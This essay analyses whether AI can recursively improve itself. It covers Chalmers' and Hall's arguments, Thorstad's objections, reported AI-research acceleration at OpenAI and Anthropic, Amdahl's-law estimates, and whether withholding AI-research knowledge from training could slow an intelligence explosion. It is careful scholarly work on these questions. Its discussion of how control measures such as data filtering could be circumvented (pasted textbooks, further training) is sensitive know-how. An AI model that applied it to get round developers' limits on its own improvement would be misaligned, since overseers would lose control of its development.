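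In the step from AI to AI+, the machine doesn't need to know anything about its own design. Chalmers expects people to build the first AI by a method they can extend. If they used machine learning, for example, they could improve the learning algorithm or let the machine learn for longer.

Machines have to do the designing later, on the way to AI++. For this step, Chalmers relies on a self-amplifying capacity. A system with more of this capacity is proportionately better at creating systems with even more of it. One such capacity is enough for his argument, so he does not need to measure intelligence or show that intelligence in general is self-amplifying. Skill in AI research is an obvious candidate, but a machine has that skill only if it has engineering and computing knowledge.

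Chalmers also considers whether the gains might shrink. If a 10% improvement were followed by one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines would level off about 21% above where they started. If every generation were 10% better than the last, the fiftieth would be about 117 times as good as the starting machines. He thinks shrinking gains are unlikely, because small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. His example is Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing of importance. But Turing had also studied mathematical logic at Cambridge and Princeton, so the example doesn't separate the effect of ability from that of knowledge.

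The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim of sustained, rapid growth in AI's intelligence needs far better evidence than its supporters have given. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Engineers doubled chip density repeatedly for decades, but a doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process and that physics limits what chips can do. More computing power may also bring disappointing gains in intelligence. While computers became exponentially faster, chess programs' ratings rose roughly in a straight line.

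These objections would apply even to a machine that knew everything about AI design, so they don't count against the premise about knowledge. The history of chips also slightly supports the case for recursive self-improvement. Progress continued because companies kept hiring more researchers, and developers can copy an AI researcher much faster than a university can train a human one. But the copies and their experiments would need chips to run on.

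### Hall's forecast

Hall addressed the premise about knowledge more directly in 2007, when he predicted that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He thought a properly structured AI would probably program better than a person of otherwise similar ability, but automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. He also pointed out that people take about a decade to become expert in a field, including AI programming.

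A machine that started learning engineering late could still catch up. Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run at 1,000 times human speed on hardware that cost the same. It could take a college course, including homework, in ten minutes. A decade of study would take less than four days at that speed, though any experiments would take as long as before.

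Programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which language models became widely useful. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Hall was wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities, though the forecast can't be strictly disproved because whether today's models are "human-level" depends on the definition.

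Developers trained models for code on purpose, as OpenAI did with Codex in 2021, because software is easy for a model to practise and companies want to sell coding tools. That is probably why AI has advanced faster at programming than at driving trucks, rather than because programming takes less intelligence.

Hall also argued that self-improvement would start slowly because AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before it could continue without limit. He thought a fast machine with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done.

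Assembling a community of AI agents has turned out to be the easy part. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by its staff finished the work in 24 days.

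Both teams started from proofs that people had already found. They did not have to choose a research direction or abandon a mistaken theory, which are the tasks Hall wanted a scientific community for. But Hall also expected a slow takeoff because he thought machines would be scarce, with one human-level AI needing one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. A company with a research-level AI today could probably run many copies of it.

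Today's leading models already have much of their makers' knowledge of AI design, because developers trained them on it. Deliberate training can therefore provide the knowledge needed for recursive self-improvement, whether or not a machine could have acquired it through intelligence alone.

### How much AI research AI does

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes a disagreement among experts about where the growing use of AI in research is leading. Some see it as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

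An early example of AI improving AI was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person gives the system a working program and a way to score it. Gemini language models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts for the models to improve further. AlphaEvolve made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power.

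AlphaEvolve thus helped train the kind of model it runs on, but people chose the problems and wrote the scoring rules. If each further round also saved 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time.

Models can now do much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

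The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

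Models do worse when success is hard to score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which its staff would need for their work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because developers can easily reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, but not for choosing a good research direction, which may take years to show results.

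OpenAI has measured the work its researchers give to agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

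These rates are well below what METR's horizons would suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with clear right answers greatly exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work, and that the gap has been growing. The comparison is imperfect because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may try harder ones as the agents improve. Even so, records of real research are better evidence about self-improvement than a test designed to be easy to mark.

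Ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

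Anthropic has also not yet reached full automation. In its history of how it builds Claude, Anthropic gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves.

### Whether the pace has changed

If AI were improving AI much faster than people can, progress should be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for evidence of this, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

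According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. In informal polls, some staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

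Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though development could accelerate further.

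By contrast, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two companies may really differ, or the measures may be too noisy to distinguish a small acceleration from a doubling. Either way, the evidence that AI helps with AI research is much stronger than the evidence that it has started an intelligence explosion. The blogger thezvi nevertheless says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

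Another measure from pretraining is a base model's loss, or log-perplexity, on text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

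Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in smaller part to automation, although it looks like what an intelligence explosion might produce. The company does say AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. It also thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. Deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but OpenAI notes that people in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

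OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, so a model can score badly because its training contained little programming. OpenAI says this makes the test a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

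### Experiments, chips and data

An AI might improve its successors without more chips if it could find better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. But McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation for AI research.

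Both can be true, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which algorithms work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments. If compute stays the same, a tenfold increase in labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 12.6 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast with ten times as much labour, a company also needs ten times as much compute.

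Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as AI made its staff more productive. If it did, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. The exact share depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute, which outsiders can't easily establish.

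Small experiments can also mislead, because some new algorithms bring almost no benefit in a small training run but a large benefit in a big one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 calculations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. This effect is a problem for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its algorithms without more chips, because the AI would never be able to do the larger runs. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress.

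Better data may matter more than better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from each year. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and tested models mostly on fairly easy questions, so the balance may differ at a leading company. If it is similar, an AI building a better successor would need to know a great deal about choosing and cleaning text, as well as about algorithms.

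People also limit the pace. At OpenAI, they still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and Anthropic said that reviewing AI-written code had become a new bottleneck.

### How much a missing skill slows the work

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job does only so much for the whole. If an AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is:

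1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose the next AI would take 100 days to develop, and the present AI can do 90 days' worth of that work a hundred times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so development takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times as fast. If the AI can speed up only half the work, development takes 50.5 days, which is about twice as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, development would be only 10 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

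Missing knowledge also limits the overall speedup, because an AI can't speed up a step it doesn't know how to do. If it could do every step a hundred times as fast, the whole job would go a hundred times as fast. If it lacked the knowledge for a tenth of the work, the job would go only 9.2 times as fast, and if it lacked the knowledge for a fifth, 4.8 times. An AI that is excellent at nearly everything could therefore still provide only a modest speedup because nobody had taught it one subject.

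AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation by 23%, but this saved only 1% of Gemini's training time because the calculation took up about 5% of that time. Similarly, if Anthropic's staff really did 55% of their work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole would work about twice as fast.

Chips make a large difference to the result. In an example with invented figures, a new generation of AI needs 10 months of software research, 12 months of chip design, and 18 months to make and install the chips. The AI can do 90% of the work in any subject it knows a hundred times as fast, but it can't speed up the factory.

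| What the AI knows | Software | Chip design | Making and installing | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months | 40 months | 1 |
| Software | 1.1 | 12 | 18 | 31.1 | 1.3 |
| Software and chip design | 1.1 | 1.3 | 18 | 20.4 | 2.0 |

If the developers kept their existing chips, only the software column would matter, and an AI that knew software but no electronics would still go 9.2 times as fast. So an AI could begin to improve itself with much less engineering knowledge than Good's definition requires. It would need the rest once better software alone stopped bringing large gains, and by then the factory might limit it more than gaps in its knowledge.

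Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the mix of work stays the same. A real company would design chips and work on software at the same time, and would do more of whatever work had become easier. The law also covers only how fast the work gets done, so it can't show whether the next AI will be much better than the last.

### Leaving AI research out of training

If an AI needs its makers' knowledge to improve itself, developers could try to withhold that knowledge by removing papers and code about machine learning from the training text. This would probably make a model worse at AI research, just as filtering out dangerous biology made O'Brien and colleagues' models worse at that subject. But those models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

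AI research would be easy to supply in the same way. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is about 15 pages long, and a model that already knew calculus, statistics and programming could probably follow it. Talkie would struggle, but it lacks nearly everything written since 1930. Developers would have to remove most of modern computing from a model's training data to make it struggle that much, which would make it useless to programmers.

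Developers would therefore have to control what the model could read after training as well as during it. They could cut it off from the internet, but any user who pasted in a textbook could restore much of the missing knowledge. People with access to a model's weights could also train it further. The filtered biology models were hard to retrain, but an AI company could afford far more training than O'Brien and colleagues tried.

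Some of the most valuable knowledge is unpublished. McCandlish said that Anthropic removed so much from METR's report partly because describing what was driving the company's progress could give other developers "a roadmap". A model trained only on public text would lack the methods behind that progress, but agents inside the company work on the code that implements them.

A company would lose a lot by keeping agents away from that code. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A company would have little reason to give up the agents unless its competitors agreed to the same limit, because it could soon fall behind.

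Withholding knowledge of neural networks from a model would hinder safety research too, because the model would be poorly suited to finding faults in them. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and on defences against dangerous agents.

Withholding knowledge might still slow self-improvement for a while. If the missing subject made up a tenth of the work, the earlier example suggests that withholding it could cut a speed-up from 9.2 times to 4.8 times, at least until the model learned the subject by reading. Developers could test this by training two models in the same way, except that one would see no text on AI research. They could then give both models the same library and ask them to improve the training of a third.

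In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that developers agree on limits for pretraining loss and other measures, which none of them would exceed until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developers would not have to keep AI research out of the training text, but they would need a fair way to compare models trained and tested on different data.
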